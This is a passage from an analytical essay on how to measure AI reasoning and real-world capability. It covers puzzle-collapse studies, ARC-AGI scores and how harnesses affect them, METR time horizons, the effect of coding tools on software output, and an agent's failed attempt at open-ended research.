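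In the Towers of Hanoi, Claude was almost always right with five discs. The models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more discs their scores fell to nearly zero. The river-crossing puzzle resembles the missionaries and cannibals puzzle that GPS solved. Actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The models mostly failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. They wrote out less reasoning as they approached the puzzle size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the method for the Towers of Hanoi didn't help.

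In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections. One was that the first version of the study had marked models wrong for not solving river crossings with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version but replied that their conclusion still held, because the models had mostly failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

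Lawsen's other objection was that writing out every move takes too much space. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for roughly 12 discs. The models failed well before that, but Lawsen thought they were cutting long answers short. When he asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, most of the answers were correct, although he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that with eight discs, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, and stopping early to save space would not explain an illegal move.

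Both sides may be partly right. Many textbooks give the method for the Towers of Hanoi, so a model can have learned it and still be unable to carry it out reliably. If a model gets each move right with a fixed probability, its chance of solving the puzzle without an error is that probability raised to the power of the number of moves.

| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
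|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A model that is 99% reliable on every move would therefore seem to collapse between five and ten discs, even if it remained just as good at choosing each move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) supports this explanation. Its method divided the work into small parts and completed more than a million steps without an error. To have a 90% chance of doing that, a system must average no more than about one error in ten million moves.

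But accumulated slips cannot explain the failures on the river puzzle with three pairs, because a model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete all 11 crossings about nine times in ten. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. Slips may not fully explain the failures on the Towers of Hanoi either. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still had trouble at about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved discs back and forth without finishing.

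Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated the river crossing using only solvable cases. Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, but struggled with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat. As in the blocks world, the number of objects is a poor measure of difficulty. The larger case is easier because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 99 trips out and 98 back. Every actor travels with their own agent, so no trip breaks the rule. With three seats this plan is impossible, and few sequences of trips work.

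The models in these studies of tower and river-crossing puzzles all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact puzzle sizes at which they failed are little evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform.

### How quickly the ARC tests fell

Models may have read about old puzzles, so the AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC tests to use only new problems. In the first version, from 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024. OpenAI's o3 model then reached 87.5%, which led *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to question whether the test had measured general intelligence at all. In March 2025 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, released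 a harder version in the same format.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player receives no instructions and is "never told the objective", so it has to experiment to learn what its actions do and what counts as winning. When Newell added a task to GPS, he had to specify both the effects of the actions and the goal.

In the April 2026 revision of its launch paper for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize gave the best score at the benchmark's release as 0.50%. That September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% under the same standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also scored 99.9% under a different setup, and many people compared that figure with earlier models' standard scores.

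The two arrangements use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, so the model does not have to work things out again. It also cut the cost of the run from $26,000 to about $19,000.

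The harness greatly affected scores, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% in the standard harness. But OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and compressing the history had tripled its scores. Some of the failures in the first months were therefore memory problems that engineers could fix without a better model.

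The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is the fair measure of how much models improved in six months, because the harness stayed the same. The 99.9% result is better evidence of what Astra can do when it keeps its earlier reasoning. Astra also needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person ARC Prize had tested.

### Another miniature, or a general method

These gains were fast partly because ARC Prize designs its tasks to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Scores on a test made of tasks that current models fail must start low, and developers then know exactly which weakness to work on. The speed of the rise therefore shows how fast developers can fix a known weakness, but not how many other weaknesses remain.

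Each of these tests can be read as another small version of the same problem. The games of ARC-AGI-3 are micro-worlds, like SHRDLU's table. Each time models mastered one version, ARC Prize had to design another to show what was missing, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target". Dreyfus would have seen these versions as a series of first steps. Developers can also train a model on similar games, even if the test games are secret.

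On the other reading, one family of general methods has solved test after test without starting again. In the 1960s, a program that solved integrals could do nothing with a geometric analogy, and a new subject usually required a new program. The language models that failed PlanBench, those that now rival planners, and those that solve ARC's games all belong to one line of development and share some of the same training. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. This looks like a limited case of what Amarel hoped for in the 1960s, when he wanted programs to choose their own representations.

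The second reading describes the methods better, because a separate solution for each small problem would not have carried over in this way. Outsiders cannot check how much special practice each model had, since the companies do not publish their full training methods. If practice on ARC-like games explains the result, Astra should do much worse on an interactive test that its developers could not have anticipated. But the first reading is right about the tests, which are closed and quick to score. A system can improve on all of them without becoming much more useful for open-ended work that is slow to judge.

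### Measuring the length of a task

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the size of many kinds of computer task by timing skilled people on them. It also records whether a model can complete each task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected its statistical model, which lowered its estimates for recent AI models by up to 20%. In May it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above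 16 hours. The tests therefore cannot show whether the trend has continued.

Systems still fail some of these tasks, but the boundary between success and failure has moved quickly. A model with a long time horizon can still fail often. If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and completes 16-hour tasks half the time, it would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about two and a half hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. An employer who needs dependable work may therefore see much less of the improvement than the 50% horizon suggests.

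### Code written and software used

Programming is a good place to compare benchmarks with real work, because developers adopted AI tools early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who began using AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity, measured by the number of changes saved to a project, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

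Much less of this reached users. MIT Sloan, in an article on the study, reports that developers with AI tools started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) gives 20% for releases in the same study. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total app use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by weak links. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and release it, and faster coding does little for these steps. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula shows how strong this effect is. If coding and all the human steps have equal weight, coding effort rises to *c* times its old level, and the human steps stay the same, output becomes

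(½ × *c*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

times its old level. A 180% rise makes *c* equal to 2.8, and output grows by about 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. With an elasticity of 1, the same rise in coding would increase output by 67%. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the result is close to what Demirer and colleagues observed.

These figures alone do not show that the tools failed. If AI-written changes wait longer for a reviewer but pass as often as other changes, the delay is in review. If firms could release more but have not reorganised their work to do so, adoption is slow. Flat app use may mean people already have the apps they want, or have limited time to use them. But some of the extra code may have been poor or unnecessary, which would be a failure of ability. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by counting changes. They would need to know how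 often reviewers reject AI-written code and how much of it developers later have to repair.

### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed most of these outside obstacles. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work.

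They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They had reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments that kept crashing, and run hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made forecasts about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents lacked judgement. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they dropped the ideas after small tests on weak data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data and, when these failed, concluded that no signal inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents mostly responded by adding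 caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This result shows a failure of ability, at least for that system, because neither a queue for review nor a lack of customers can explain it. The evidence is still thin, since the study covered two questions and the graders had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues retested one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software and found nearly all the same faults, but stronger models have appeared since.

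Agents have beaten experts at narrower research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, where a program can score every attempt. The gap between those tasks and the two papers resembles the old gap between toy problems and full-sized ones. But while the combinatorial explosion stopped many early programs, the agents had time and money left over on the two papers and failed to recognise which results were worth having.

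The length of the tasks could also be part of the explanation, because the original researchers spent months on their questions, far longer than any task METR has measured. Giving agents open-ended questions that an expert can settle in a day would test whether length or the lack of a clear score is the bigger obstacle. If the agents still failed, the lack of a clear score would matter more. The logs give some reason to expect failure, since both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours.
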